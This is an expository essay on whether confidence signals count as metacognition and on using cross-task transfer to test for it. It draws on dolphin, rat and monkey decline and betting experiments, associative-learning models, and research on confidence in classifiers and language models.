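# Cross-task transfer as a test for metacognition

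## Confidence, uncertainty and why metacognition needs a criterion

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognition. A student who skips an exam question because she cannot recall the answer, and returns to it after answering the ones she is sure of, is monitoring her memory and adjusting her behaviour in response. Psychologists first studied this ability in people and began studying it in animals in the 1990s. Computer scientists now look for it in AI systems. Much of this work relies on some measure of confidence. The subject does a task and indicates how likely it is to be right, and the experimenter checks whether this measure correlates with success.

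Signs of this kind are easy to find. An image classifier, for example, is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Its last layer computes one score per category, say 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −0.8 for fox. A formula called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives 70% cat, 26% dog and 4% fox. In a reasonably well-trained network, the top percentage tends to be lower for photographs that the network gets wrong, so it is a signal of the network's own likely error. If such a signal is enough for self-evaluation, then almost every statistical model evaluates itself, including a simple regression that predicts rain from air pressure.

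Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, discussed this problem in relation to higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents that state. Neuroscientists often treat a match between confidence and performance as evidence of awareness. But softmax also provides an estimate of uncertainty, and if such an estimate were sufficient, most computer vision networks would be conscious. Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, wrote that because confidence is so simple to compute in AI systems, it is "unclear whether confidence counts as a meta-representation", a representation of another representation. If the definition were loosened to include any transformation of a representation, every layer of a network would be a meta-representation of the layer before it.

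Their argument was about consciousness, but the same worry applies to metacognition, and some people don't find the permissive answer absurd. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming suggested in *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (Scientific American, 2014) that IBM's Watson might have a form of metacognition. Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, computed a confidence rating for each answer and used it to decide whether to buzz.

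Research on language models has inherited this loose usage. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no clear definition. Some groups use the word for a model's ability to judge its competence from its internal representations, while others use it for little more than rereading and revising an answer. The survey also lists studies that reach opposite conclusions about whether language models have metacognition at all. Some of that disagreement is probably due to different definitions of the word.

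The choice of definition affects what a benchmark score means. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a "meta-evaluation" task of 453 questions, in which a model answers, reports its confidence, and is scored on the accuracy of that report, whether or not the answer is right. Some of the questions tend to draw confident responses and some tend to draw unconfident ones, so a model could do fairly well by recognising hard-looking questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes the general point that lower confidence on questions that seem difficult may make a model more reliable in practice without reflecting any self-knowledge.

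### What a confidence score measures

The *first-order task* is the task itself, such as saying which of two lines is longer. An *uncertainty signal* is any quantity, internal or expressed, that varies with how likely the answer is to be wrong, such as the time a person takes to choose a line. *Confidence* is, more narrowly, an estimate of the probability that one's own answer is correct, as in "I'm 80% sure it's the left one".

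The classifier illustrates why the difference is hard to pin down. Its 70% can mean that the photograph has a 70% chance of showing a cat, which is a claim about the photograph, or that the answer "cat" has a 70% chance of being correct, which is a claim about the network's own performance. When the system answers "cat", the two probabilities are equal, so we can't tell from the number alone whether it is *self-directed*, meaning about the system's own state or performance.

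Being uncertain also doesn't require thinking about oneself. The philosopher Rosa (2026) points out in *Can machines be uncertain?* that small children and animals can be uncertain about a question without believing anything about what they know. An animal that is unsure whether a predator is in the cave may be processing information only about the cave.

Researchers grade confidence in two ways. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency of success, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the example of someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct answer and 99% on every wrong one. This person discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated.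 Conversely, a system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% on every trial has perfect calibration and no discrimination.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. How well confidence can discriminate depends partly on how good the system is at the first-order task, because the same evidence usually informs both the answer and the confidence. A drop in AUC from one task to another may therefore reflect a harder task rather than worse self-monitoring.

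Psychologists correct for this with a quantity called meta-d′. Ordinary d′ measures how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If meta-d′ divided by d′ equals 1, the confidence ratings reflect all the information available for the answer. Servajean and Servajean tested three language models, including GPT-5, on three yes-or-no style tasks, and the ratio was between 0.5 and 1 every time.

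All of these measures grade the signal's accuracy but don't identify its source. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of source. A *public cue* is information that an outside observer could use to predict success, such as the type of question or a visible hesitation. A *private cue* is information that only the performer has, such as the strength of a memory. Suppose a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology. If you are a psychologist, you will say yes, and your friend could have predicted your success about as well as you did. Now suppose a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You have to try to recall it, and the result lets you predict your success better than anyone else could. Both judgments may be accurate, but only the one about Skinner draws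 on a private cue.

### The dolphin and the third paddle

Animals cannot state their confidence as a percentage, so experimenters let them decline trials instead. In the *decline-response* method, an animal gets a mix of easy and hard trials and can also make a response that skips the current trial in return for a small sure reward or an easier trial. An animal that monitors its own chances of success should skip the trials it would otherwise get wrong.

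The psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues introduced this approach in 1995 with a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua. On half the trials Natua heard a tone of 2100 Hz, for which one paddle was correct. On the other half the tone was between 1200 and 2099 Hz, and a different paddle was correct. Natua received fish for a right answer and a timeout for a wrong one. After Natua had learned the task, the experimenters added a third paddle that replaced the current trial with an easy one, a tone of 1200 Hz.

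Natua rarely touched the third paddle after low tones and used it mostly near 2100 Hz. According to Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, he used it most for tones 14 Hz below 2100 Hz, a gap of about an eighth of a semitone, where his choices between the other two paddles were at chance. He swam at the paddles so fast on easy trials that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics, but on hard trials he slowed down, wavered and waggled his head. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, report that observers who did not know the pitch of the tones rated this behaviour, and that the ratings for hesitation followed the same curve across pitch as the use of the third paddle.

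It is natural to read all this as "I am unsure which tone that was". But "tones near 2100 Hz pay badly" predicts the same result, and a little algebra shows how completely the two coincide. Let $x$ be the pitch that Natua seems to hear, and $p(x)$ the chance that his better choice of paddle is right when he hears it. Let a correct answer be worth $F$, an error cost $T$, and a decline be worth $D$. Answering then pays, on average,

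$$V(x) = p(x)F - (1 - p(x))T.$$

An animal that has simply learned from experience what each apparent pitch pays will decline when $V(x) < D$. An animal that estimates its own chance of being right will decline when that chance is too low to be worth the risk, which is when

$$p(x) < \frac{D + T}{F + T}.$$

This is the same inequality rearranged. If both animals have learned their quantities accurately, they decline exactly the same trials. The location of the peak doesn't distinguish the two accounts either. Half of all tones were exactly 2100 Hz, so a tone that sounded like 2100 Hz usually was, and answering was usually rewarded. Answering was least rewarding when a tone sounded slightly lower, so both accounts predict the peak there.

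Smith and colleagues conceded in 2009 that the dolphin result was open to such a reading. Threshold tones brought timeouts, so Natua may have come to find them slightly aversive and learned to avoid them. Hampton suggested that Natua might instead have used his own hesitation as the cue, having learned that slow trials tend to go badly. Hampton's other possibility was that the responses competed, and Natua chose the third paddle when he was only weakly inclined to press either of the main two. Natua's wavering looked like the best sign that he felt doubt, but it could also have served as a public cue.

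By 2019 Smith had become much less accommodating. He and his co-authors argued that an animal could not attach a habit to a tone at threshold, because no known auditory system could pick out a separate class of tones about an eighth of a semitone from the standard, with trials about a minute apart. This is a good objection to the idea that Natua recognised a third kind of tone. It is weaker against the idea that learned reward values vary smoothly with apparent pitch, and critics had built mathematical models of this kind that reproduced the data. Smith and colleagues reply that such models are psychologically empty, because they would fit an obviously metacognitive human equally well. They may be right, but in saying so they concede that the choice data alone cannot settle whether Natua was metacognitive.

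Any study that uses these methods has the same ambiguity. In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke apply an established procedure from this literature to vision-language models and reinforcement learning agents. Reinforcement learning agents are designed to learn from reward, so the payoff reading is plausible for them.

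### Three senses of the word

Whether Natua showed metacognition also depends on which of three things the word means.

Metacognition can mean that one process controls another. A student who spends the most study time on the longest chapter is regulating her own learning, although anyone could have drawn up the same timetable by looking at the book. Hampton uses a broad definition of this sort, which requires adaptive control of cognition by any mechanism and a measured link between the controlling behaviour and success. He says plainly that Natua meets it.

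It can also mean that the system has a signal that tracks its own accuracy. Such a signal need not come from a separate monitor. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes an experiment by Kiani and colleagues in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and could sometimes take a smaller sure reward instead. Some neurons in the parietal cortex fired more as evidence for a direction built up, and they fired at an intermediate level on trials where the monkeys took the sure reward. The experimenters concluded that confidence arises from the decision process itself. Yeung and Summerfield doubt that this explanation is complete, because people sometimes change their minds just after choosing, so some processing must continue after the choice. But that processing may only be further weighing of the same evidence, which would still be a judgment about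 the dots.

Some researchers call a capacity at this level *procedural* metacognition. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of the rule "if it cannot be remembered easily, seek more information", which an animal might follow without representing the rule. On that paper's account, the cue must still be private. The philosopher Peter Carruthers also explains the animal results without supposing that the animals represent their own mental states, but he therefore does not count the results as metacognition.

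In the most demanding sense of metacognition, a system must have a state that is about another of its own states, such as "my answer was a guess". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a state is not about another just because the two covary. A language model uses its own internal activity to label a review as positive, but nobody concludes from this that it is introspecting on its representations of sentiment.

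The cat classifier has a signal that tracks its accuracy. It has no control unless something acts on that signal, as Watson acted on its own, and there is no reason to think it has thoughts about its answers. People who call the classifier metacognitive and people who find that silly may agree on every fact about it.

### Ways to keep the classifier out

A definition that excludes the classifier needs a further condition, and researchers have proposed several. Singh and colleagues require that a system represent its own states and have *privileged access* to them. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines privileged access as a way of learning about a system's internal states that is more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same resources.

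*Cross-task transfer* requires a system to use a confidence signal accurately on a new first-order task, without retraining of that signal. One practical advantage of this condition is that testing it takes only a second task. Singh and colleagues accept that accurate reports can never establish representation by themselves, and they also ask for evidence about the system's internal organisation, which is hard to get from a dolphin. If Natua had learned that tones near 2100 Hz bring little reward, that would not help him judge, say, which of two patterns had more dots, whereas having learned what to do when unsure might.

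## The argument that real self-evaluation must transfer

Hampton proposed a version of this test for Natua. The experimenters would keep the three paddles but raise every pitch, so that the standard tone was 3100 Hz and the lower tones ran from 2200 to 3099 Hz. If Natua had learned to press the third paddle when he was unsure, he should keep skipping the hard trials, now those with tones just under 3100 Hz. If he had only learned to press it for tones just under 2100 Hz, he would have to learn by trial and error which of the new tones earned fewer rewards.

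The same reasoning applies to any confidence signal:

1. When a system has learned to signal uncertainty on one task, the stimuli of that task may be enough to explain the signal.
2. Uncertainty about one's own answer can arise in any task, whether the question is about a tone, a spelling or a face.
3. So a signal that tracks this uncertainty should work on a new task at once.
4. A signal that depends on the old stimuli should fail on the new task, which doesn't contain them.
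5. So transfer separates the two kinds of signal.

Brown (2015) makes nearly this argument in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, reasoning that monkeys that use private cues should transfer immediately, while those that use only public cues probably won't.

The dolphin experiment is a good example of premise 1, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. The step from premise 2 to premise 3 is weaker, because someone can be unsure about both spelling and geography yet have a good sense of her own accuracy only in spelling. Premise 4 also has exceptions, since hesitation accompanies hard trials in many tasks and a rule about hesitation could transfer to new tasks.

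### Two agents and two tasks

In Brown's experiments, a correct answer earned two food pellets, an error earned none, and declining earned one. By the same inequality as for Natua, declining earns more pellets on average than answering when the chance of being right is below 0.5.

The task is to find the circle that is 100 pixels wide among four circles. The other three are the same wrong size, and the closer that size is to 100 pixels, the harder the trial. At the hardest level, all four circles are identical and the computer picks one as "correct", so the chance of success is one in four. The other success rates below are invented for illustration.

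| Difficulty level | Size difference (pixels) | Chance of success | Average pellets for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.95 | 1.90 | answer |
| 2 | 18 | 0.85 | 1.70 | answer |
| 3 | 12 | 0.70 | 1.40 | answer |
| 4 | 6 | 0.55 | 1.10 | answer |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | decline |

Agent A has a table, learned from long experience, that lists the sizes of the wrong circles, with "decline" next to 100 pixels and "answer" next to every other size. Agent B has no table and instead estimates its own chance of success on each trial, declining when the estimate is below 0.5. If B's estimates are accurate, the two agents make the same choice on every trial. When all five levels are equally common, both earn 1.42 pellets per trial, compared with 1.32 for an agent that always answers.

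Now both agents learn to pick out a square of a particular grey from three lighter or darker ones. They practise without the option to decline until their success rates match those in the table, and then the option comes back. If B's estimates are still accurate, it declines only at level 5 and again earns 1.42 pellets. A's table has no entries for greys, so A uses some default. It would earn 1.32 pellets if it always answered, 1 if it always declined, and about 1.26 if it declined a random fifth of the trials. In each case A declines equally often at all five levels, because nothing in its table distinguishes one grey from another.

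The evidence for transfer is therefore that animals decline harder trials of the new task more often than easier ones. The overall decline rate is much less informative. For example, two of Brown's monkeys declined every brightness trial they could, which might mean that they doubted all their answers or that they didn't know what the decline option was for.

A is also a rather crude alternative to B. An agent that had learned during practice how much reward each grey usually brings could decline the right trials as soon as the option returned, without estimating anything about itself. So the brightness test distinguishes B from A, but not from every agent that lacks self-evaluation.

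### Why the signal must work at once

Suppose A answers by default and keeps a tally of its rewards. After ten attempts at level 5, there is a 92% chance that it has got fewer than five right and so earned less than one pellet per attempt. It can then add "decline when the wrong squares are this grey" to its table. From then on its choices match B's again, so success late in training is no evidence against A.

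Brown therefore analysed only the first session in which the monkeys could decline on a new task. Even one session may give a quick learner enough feedback to rebuild the rule. Sessions on the size task had 180 trials, with 36 at each level, and the monkey had to answer on 12 of those 36. The first few trials are least affected by this learning, but they are too few to measure a decline rate precisely.

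"At once" allows the subject to practise the new first-order task, but not to practise declining on it. Without practice on the task, every answer would be a guess. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, consider a test in which the animal meets a completely untrained task. B would decline every trial, but so would an animal that simply had little inclination to give either answer. A useful test therefore needs a task on which the subject is already good at the easy trials and bad at the hard ones.

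### Evidence or definition

The claim that metacognition should transfer has two readings. On the *evidential reading*, transfer is evidence that a signal is metacognitive. On the *constitutive reading*, a signal that does not transfer is not metacognition.

The evidential reading depends mostly on premise 4, that signals tied to the old stimuli fail on new tasks. It allows exceptions, as long as these signals transfer less often than signals of the subject's own uncertainty do. The constitutive reading depends on premise 3, with "should work" strengthened to "must work". A single signal that tracked a system's own uncertainty on one task and failed on another would refute this stronger premise. Even if premise 3 had no exceptions, it would not quite be enough, because a test can be perfectly reliable without defining what it tests for, as a pregnancy test that never erred would be.

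An example with made-up numbers shows how much stronger the constitutive reading is. Suppose that before the test, an animal is equally likely to be like A or like B. An animal like B has a 60% chance of transferring at once, because the new setting might confuse it, and an animal like A has a 10% chance of appearing to transfer by luck. If the animal transfers, the probability that it is like B rises to 86%. If it fails, the probability falls only to 31%. Failure would reduce it to zero only if animals like B were certain to transfer.

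The experimenters here use transfer as evidence of metacognition. Hampton's broad definition of metacognition doesn't mention transfer, and neither does Crystal and Foote's (a secondary representation that operates on a primary one) or Brown's (access to one's own cognitive states). Crystal (2019) recalls that, after he and Foote found in 2007 that rats declined difficult tests, they planned to check for immediate generalization next, which is how one would treat further evidence. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) likewise presents transfer tests as a reply to the objection that animals merely learn by association.

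The constitutive reading has some appeal because it quickly settles the case of the cat classifier, whose percentages exist only for the categories it has learned. But it has a consequence for B that is hard to accept. Suppose B becomes overconfident on brightness and overestimates its chance of success by 0.3 at the hardest level. Its estimate there is now 0.55, so it answers every trial and behaves just like an A that defaults to answering. The constitutive reading then implies that B's signal was never metacognition, even on the size task, where B was estimating its own chance of success.

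If B's estimates still fall from level 1 to level 5, its confidence has lost only calibration on the new task, not discrimination. The experimenters can't see this, because the decline option shows only whether an estimate is above or below 0.5. A rating scale might have shown the decrease.

Failure to transfer can also have more ordinary causes. In the example, declining correctly earns only ten extra pellets per hundred trials, so an animal might not bother. It might also fail to notice that the old option applies to the new task. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* describes an experiment in which four species of great ape learned to solve one trap problem, then failed to apply what they had learned to another that worked the same way. The experimenters couldn't tell whether the apes had missed the principle or the analogy between the two problems.

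Brown's monkeys, as a group, failed to transfer to the brightness task, but they did transfer in the first session of some later tasks. One of Brown's explanations is that the monkeys at first relied on the stimuli, which were easy to notice, and switched to their own uncertainty after several tasks had made the stimuli a poor guide. If so, the early failure reflected the signal they were using at the time and did not show that they lacked another.

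### What changes between the tasks

Transfer tests vary in how much they change, and each is evidence only against explanations that depend on what it changed. According to Hampton, if a response generalizes immediately to new stimuli, we can safely conclude that the changed stimuli did not control it.

The smallest change is to use *new stimuli* in the same task, as in the 3100 Hz test for Natua. Success would count against the explanation that the animal memorised a set of tones, but not against the explanation that it follows the rule "use the third paddle for tones slightly below the highest one". A test is weaker still if the new stimuli continue a series that the animal already knows. In Crystal and Foote's example, an animal trains on a memory task with some delays and is then tested with others. If it already declines more often as delays get longer, it can extend that habit to the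 new delays.

A *new task of the same kind* changes the property that matters, such as from size to brightness. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response* reports a test of this general type, in which four monkeys carried the uncertain response over to two familiar tasks without further training. But tasks of the same kind can still share a visible sign of difficulty. In both the circle and square tasks, the four shapes look alike on the hard trials, so the rule "decline when everything looks the same" would work on both.

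Moving to a *new domain*, such as from perception to memory, can remove that sign. In Brown's memory task, the monkey saw one picture, waited between 0.2 and 48 seconds, and then had to choose it from four. The same four pictures appeared on every trial, so the display looked the same whether or not the monkey remembered. The length of the wait was still a public cue, but the monkeys could not have learned about it from circles or squares.

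The last kind of change is to *how the subject expresses or uses its confidence*. An animal that has learned to decline might have to bet on an answer it has already given, or ask for help. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, report that monkeys with previous training in confidence judgments could also learn to request hints. This isn't strictly cross-task transfer, because the first-order task can stay the same. It addresses a different worry, that the animal has only a habit of pressing one particular button and nothing general enough to call confidence. "At once" is also harder to apply here, since the animal has to learn what the new button does before it can use it to express confidence or seek help.

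An animal that copes with one of these changes may not cope with another. One monkey might carry the decline option from pictures to memories but not know how to bet, while another might bet well on pictures but judge its memory poorly. Experimenters can also combine the changes. *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* describes successive tasks that differ in kind, which removes many of the learned cues that might help an animal transfer. Subias and colleagues suggest mixing tasks within a single session, which could help show whether an animal has one flexible strategy or a separate one for each task.

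The most common reason for requiring transfer is to exclude the possibility that learned rules about particular stimuli explain the performance. Another is the idea that confidence belongs on a shared scale, so that a person can compare how sure she is of a name with how sure she is of a colour. A practical reason is that an estimate of one's own accuracy should be available to any decision that depends on it. Hampton (2019), in *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight*, takes even weak generalization across domains as a sign of this flexibility.

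## Transfer as a way to rule out learned responses to stimuli

Comparative psychologists, who study how minds differ between species, try to explain an animal's behaviour at the lowest psychological level that will account for it, a rule known as Morgan's canon. If rewards and habits are enough to produce a behaviour, they don't credit the animal with thoughts about its own thoughts. Smith and colleagues, whose dolphin experiment had started the field, admitted in 2009 that few claims have been more open to challenge under this rule than the claim that animals have metacognition.

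They worried about three features of a typical decline experiment. The same hard stimuli recur, so the animal can come to dislike them. Feedback follows every trial, so the animal can learn what reward to expect from each stimulus. Many experimenters also give food for declining, which could make the response attractive even if the animal feels no doubt.

A transfer test mainly addresses the possibility that an animal has learned to dislike particular stimuli. But animals can also learn from rewards in other ways, and some of what they learn might carry over to a new task. A transfer test is therefore stronger evidence against some simpler explanations than against others.

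### How rewards alone can produce the pattern

A simpler explanation has to account for experiments like the one Foote and Crystal published in 2007. A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. Before the levers appeared, the rat could poke its nose into one hole to take this test or into another to decline it. A correct answer earned six pellets, declining earned three, and an error earned none. On some trials, the experimenters removed the option to decline.

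Crystal (2019) writes in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* that the rats declined most often when the noise was of intermediate length and so hard to classify, and that they were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on forced tests. This advantage was larger for harder noises. The data come from only three rats because the other five never learned to decline, as Roberts, McMillan and colleagues point out in *Information Seeking in Animals*.

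The accuracy advantage was the more impressive result. A rat that avoided noises of middling length out of habit would decline more of them, but it isn't obvious why it would judge a 4-second noise more accurately when it had chosen to than when it had no choice. It looks as if the rat could tell on each trial whether it had a good idea of the answer.

In 2008 Smith, Beran, Couchman and Coutinho published a model that produces both results without any self-monitoring. It works like this:

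1. A stimulus leaves an impression on the animal, and the same stimulus leaves a slightly different impression each time.
2. Each answer has a strength, which is highest for impressions at its own end of the range and falls off exponentially towards the other end.
3. Declining has the same strength for every impression.
4. The animal makes whichever response is strongest.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is enough. Let impressions run from 0 (clearly short) to 10 (clearly long). At impression $x$, let the strength of "short" be $e^{-0.2x}$, the strength of "long" be $e^{-0.2(10-x)}$ and the strength of declining be 0.45. Then "short" wins below about 4, "long" wins above about 6, and declining wins in between. Suppose impressions scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1.

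When a noise has a true value of 4, this animal declines the test 48% of the time. It is right on 84% of forced tests and 96% of the tests it chooses to take, because most of the misleading impressions land in the middle, where it declines. When the noise is an easy one with a true value of 2, the animal declines only 2% of the time and is almost always right, whether the test is forced or chosen. Its accuracy advantage on chosen tests grows with difficulty, as it did in the rats, but the animal never estimates its chance of being right.

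The strengths could come from ordinary learning. In a textbook learning rule, the strength $V$ of a response moves a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward $r$ that the response has just earned:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V).$$

Over many trials, $V$ settles near the average reward for making that response to that impression, and this value partly carries over to similar impressions. The answer "short" becomes strong for impressions where it usually earned six pellets and weaker for those where it often earned nothing. But average reward can't fully explain why the rats declined, because guessing between two levers earns three pellets on average, the same as declining. Perhaps they preferred a sure reward to a gamble. A rat that estimated its own chances would have needed such a preference too.

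Other researchers have built models of the same kind. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti's 2009 model is closely tied to the procedure of experiments like the one with rats. Le Pelley's 2012 model uses only basic principles of associative learning and covers a wider range of designs. Crystal reports that Le Pelley's model reproduces his own rat data and several of the best-known results from monkeys. Crystal had believed that ordinary psychological processes could not produce the two results together until the 2008 model changed his mind.

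These models matter for transfer because they differ in what the animal learns. Crystal distinguishes a *stimulus-response* hypothesis, on which the animal has learned to decline when it meets particular stimuli, from a *stimulus-independent* hypothesis, on which the tendency to decline is equally strong for all stimuli. Agent A, with its table of circle sizes, fits the stimulus-response hypothesis and fails on a new task. An animal that works like the 2008 model should pass, because practice on the new task makes its answers strong for easy stimuli and weak for hard ones. When the decline option returns with its old strength, it is stronger than only the weak answers, so the animal declines the hard stimuli from the first session. Immediate transfer is therefore good evidence against a learned table of stimuli to decline, but no evidence against the 2008 model.

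### What a change of task removes

Hampton sorted the possible explanations by what controls the animal's response.

| Source of control | What happens on a hard trial | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cues | The animal recognises a tone, a similarity or a long delay that has gone badly before | Change the stimuli or the task |
| Behavioural cues | The animal notices that it is hesitating or wavering | Offer the choice before the test appears |
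| Response competition | No answer is strong enough to beat declining | Offer the choice before or after the test |
| Introspection | The animal detects that its memory is weak or that it is uncertain | (inferred when the others fail) |

Changing the task removes only the environmental cues that differ between the two tasks. Hampton's environmental cues include an itch or a sudden noise in the room, which could distract an animal and also become its signal to decline. An itch is as likely during a memory test as during a brightness test, so it can remain a cue after the change. Hesitation can also remain, as can competition between answering and declining, which the 2008 model in effect describes mathematically.

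Hampton infers introspection by ruling out other explanations, because animals can't report what they based a choice on. The inference could be wrong if his list of alternatives is incomplete, and he doubts that it is complete. Most of the studies he reviewed also failed to rule out at least one alternative on the list. The rats chose before the levers appeared, so hesitation is an unlikely cue, but they never had a transfer test and may have learned which durations to avoid. Some monkeys passed transfer tests but chose after answering, so they might have relied on how long they had taken. These results shouldn't be combined, because ruling out a cue in rats doesn't rule it out in monkeys. Ideally, the same animals would take several tests, each with different cues missing.

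### Bets, hints and delayed feedback

*Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response* (Washburn, Smith and Shields, 2006) reports a transfer test on two very different tasks: two-choice discrimination learning, in which the animal learns by trial and error which of two options earns a reward, and matching a picture to its mirror image. When the uncertain response became available on these tasks, the monkeys used it significantly less on trials where they might have known the answer.

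Remembering which stimuli were bad in earlier tasks probably couldn't have helped the monkeys. But a simpler rule, skipping anything unfamiliar, could have helped, at least in discrimination learning. A monkey can't know the answer the first time it sees a new pair of options, so one that followed this rule would seem to recognize when it didn't know the answer.

Kornell and colleagues asked monkeys to bet on answers they had already given. The monkeys learned to do this on perceptual tasks and then transferred it immediately to a new perceptual task and to a working-memory task. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on information seeking in an arctic fox, describes the memory task. A monkey saw six pictures and then a set of nine, and had to touch the one that had been among the six. Before getting any feedback, it saw two icons and chose one. If it chose the risky icon,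 it won three tokens for a right answer and lost three for a wrong one. If it chose the safe icon, it always won one token. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food.

If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, the risky icon is the better bet when $3p - 3(1-p) > 1$, or when $p$ is above two thirds. A monkey that has no memory of the answer and guesses among nine pictures is right one time in nine, so it should choose the safe icon. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

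This is one of the better results in favor of metacognition, because the stimuli were new and the task had changed from perception to memory. The simple form of the 2008 model also has trouble explaining the bets, since the answer no longer competes with any other response by the time the icons appear. Hampton accepts that the experiment rules out environmental cues and response competition, but he still counts response time as a possible cue because the monkeys were slower both when they answered incorrectly and when they went on to bet low.

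In Kornell and colleagues' second experiment, monkeys could ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. A monkey could have learned to ask for a hint whenever a problem was new, because new problems were the ones it got wrong.

Birds can pass a weaker version of the betting test. In a study reviewed by Roberts and colleagues, Nakamura and colleagues had six pigeons and three bantams bet on their answers in a memory task. Eight of the nine birds chose the safe icon more often after errors, and some of them continued to do so with new stimuli. Most earlier attempts to find metacognition in pigeons had failed. If transfer to new stimuli is enough to show metacognition, these birds should probably be included.

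Experimenters can stop an animal from learning a new rule during the transfer test by hiding which answers were rewarded and which were penalized. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* (2006), monkeys judged whether displays were sparse or dense and got no feedback until they had completed a whole block of trials. Each monkey then received all its rewards together, followed by all its timeouts, so it could not link an outcome to a particular display.

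One of the two monkeys still declined adaptively, and he continued to do so with new ranges of density. Smith and colleagues note that he declined two density levels equally often, even though his answers were right 95% of the time at one level and 24% at the other. A monkey that avoided stimuli that rarely earned rewards should have declined far more often at the 24% level.

This is strong evidence that he wasn't following payoffs, but it is less clear evidence of self-evaluation, because a monkey with an accurate sense of its own chances should also have declined more often at the 24% level. Smith and colleagues think he was unsure near his own boundary between sparse and dense, which was apparently in the wrong place.

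The 2008 model could produce the same pattern if the two levels were on either side of the point where the monkey's two answers were equally strong. The monkey would only need to have learned the answers at the ends of the range. He could have learned them from the brief periods of ordinary feedback he got on the easiest displays whenever he entered a new range. Crystal argues that the model accounts for this kind of experiment in general.

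*Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (Couchman and colleagues, 2010) tested humans and monkeys on a series of different tasks, giving them feedback late and out of order on each one. Both species still declined the hardest trials. In simpler transfer tests, a monkey could learn during the test which new stimuli to avoid. The delayed, reordered feedback left very little chance of that here. Yet Crystal lists this experiment among those whose results Le Pelley's model reproduces.

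Crystal argues that if a learning model produces a result, the result doesn't require metacognition. Fitting the data afterwards doesn't prove that monkeys work the way the model does. He also complains that metacognitive accounts have no model of comparable detail, with explicit stages of processing. Until someone builds one, researchers are comparing calculations with a verbal description, and it is hard to find an experiment for which the two must predict different results.

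### Brown's monkeys

Brown's series of transfer tests is the most informative because the same monkeys took five in a row. She reported it in a 2015 thesis, and Brown, Templer and Hampton published it in 2017. To qualify, a monkey had to decline the hardest level of the circle task at least 30 percentage points more often than the easiest, averaged over five sessions. When monkeys were slow to learn this, Brown lengthened their timeouts, in some cases from half a second to four minutes. Eight of the twelve monkeys qualified.

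They then judged brightness, the length of an arc and the rotation of a pattern of dots. The memory task followed, first with the decline option next to the four pictures and later with the option before the pictures appeared. Before each transfer test, they practised the new task without the decline option. After the test, they continued with the option available until they reached the 30-point gap on that task as well. By the time they reached rotation, they had learned to decline appropriately on three tasks.

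The table gives results for the first session of each test and the last training session on size. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if difficulty made no difference to declining. The last column, calculated from Brown's statistics, is the average gap between the hardest and easiest levels divided by how much that gap varied between monkeys.

| Task | Monkeys | *p*, all five levels | *p*, hardest against easiest | Standardised gap |
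|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (training) | 8 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | 2.2 |
| Brightness | 8 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Arc length | 7 | 0.06 | < 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Rotation | 7 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Memory, choice alongside test | 7 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | 2.9 |
| Memory, choice before test | 6 | < 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.0 |

The monkeys declined 69% of the trials where they had the option on brightness, compared with 40% on size. Two monkeys declined every time on brightness, and one of them then left the study because he was completing too few trials. The effect of difficulty is significant for the other six, but leaving out the animals that failed is a generous way to analyse a transfer test.

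Brown describes rotation as the first robust success. The *p*-values support this, but the standardised gap was almost as large for arc length, and with seven animals a small change can move a result across the significance threshold. It is safer to say that transfer was weak on brightness, moderate on the next two tasks and strong on the first memory test. The gap on that memory test was even larger than on size, the task on which the monkeys had qualified by showing a large gap. The result for choosing before the test is mixed, but about as strong as the result for rotation.

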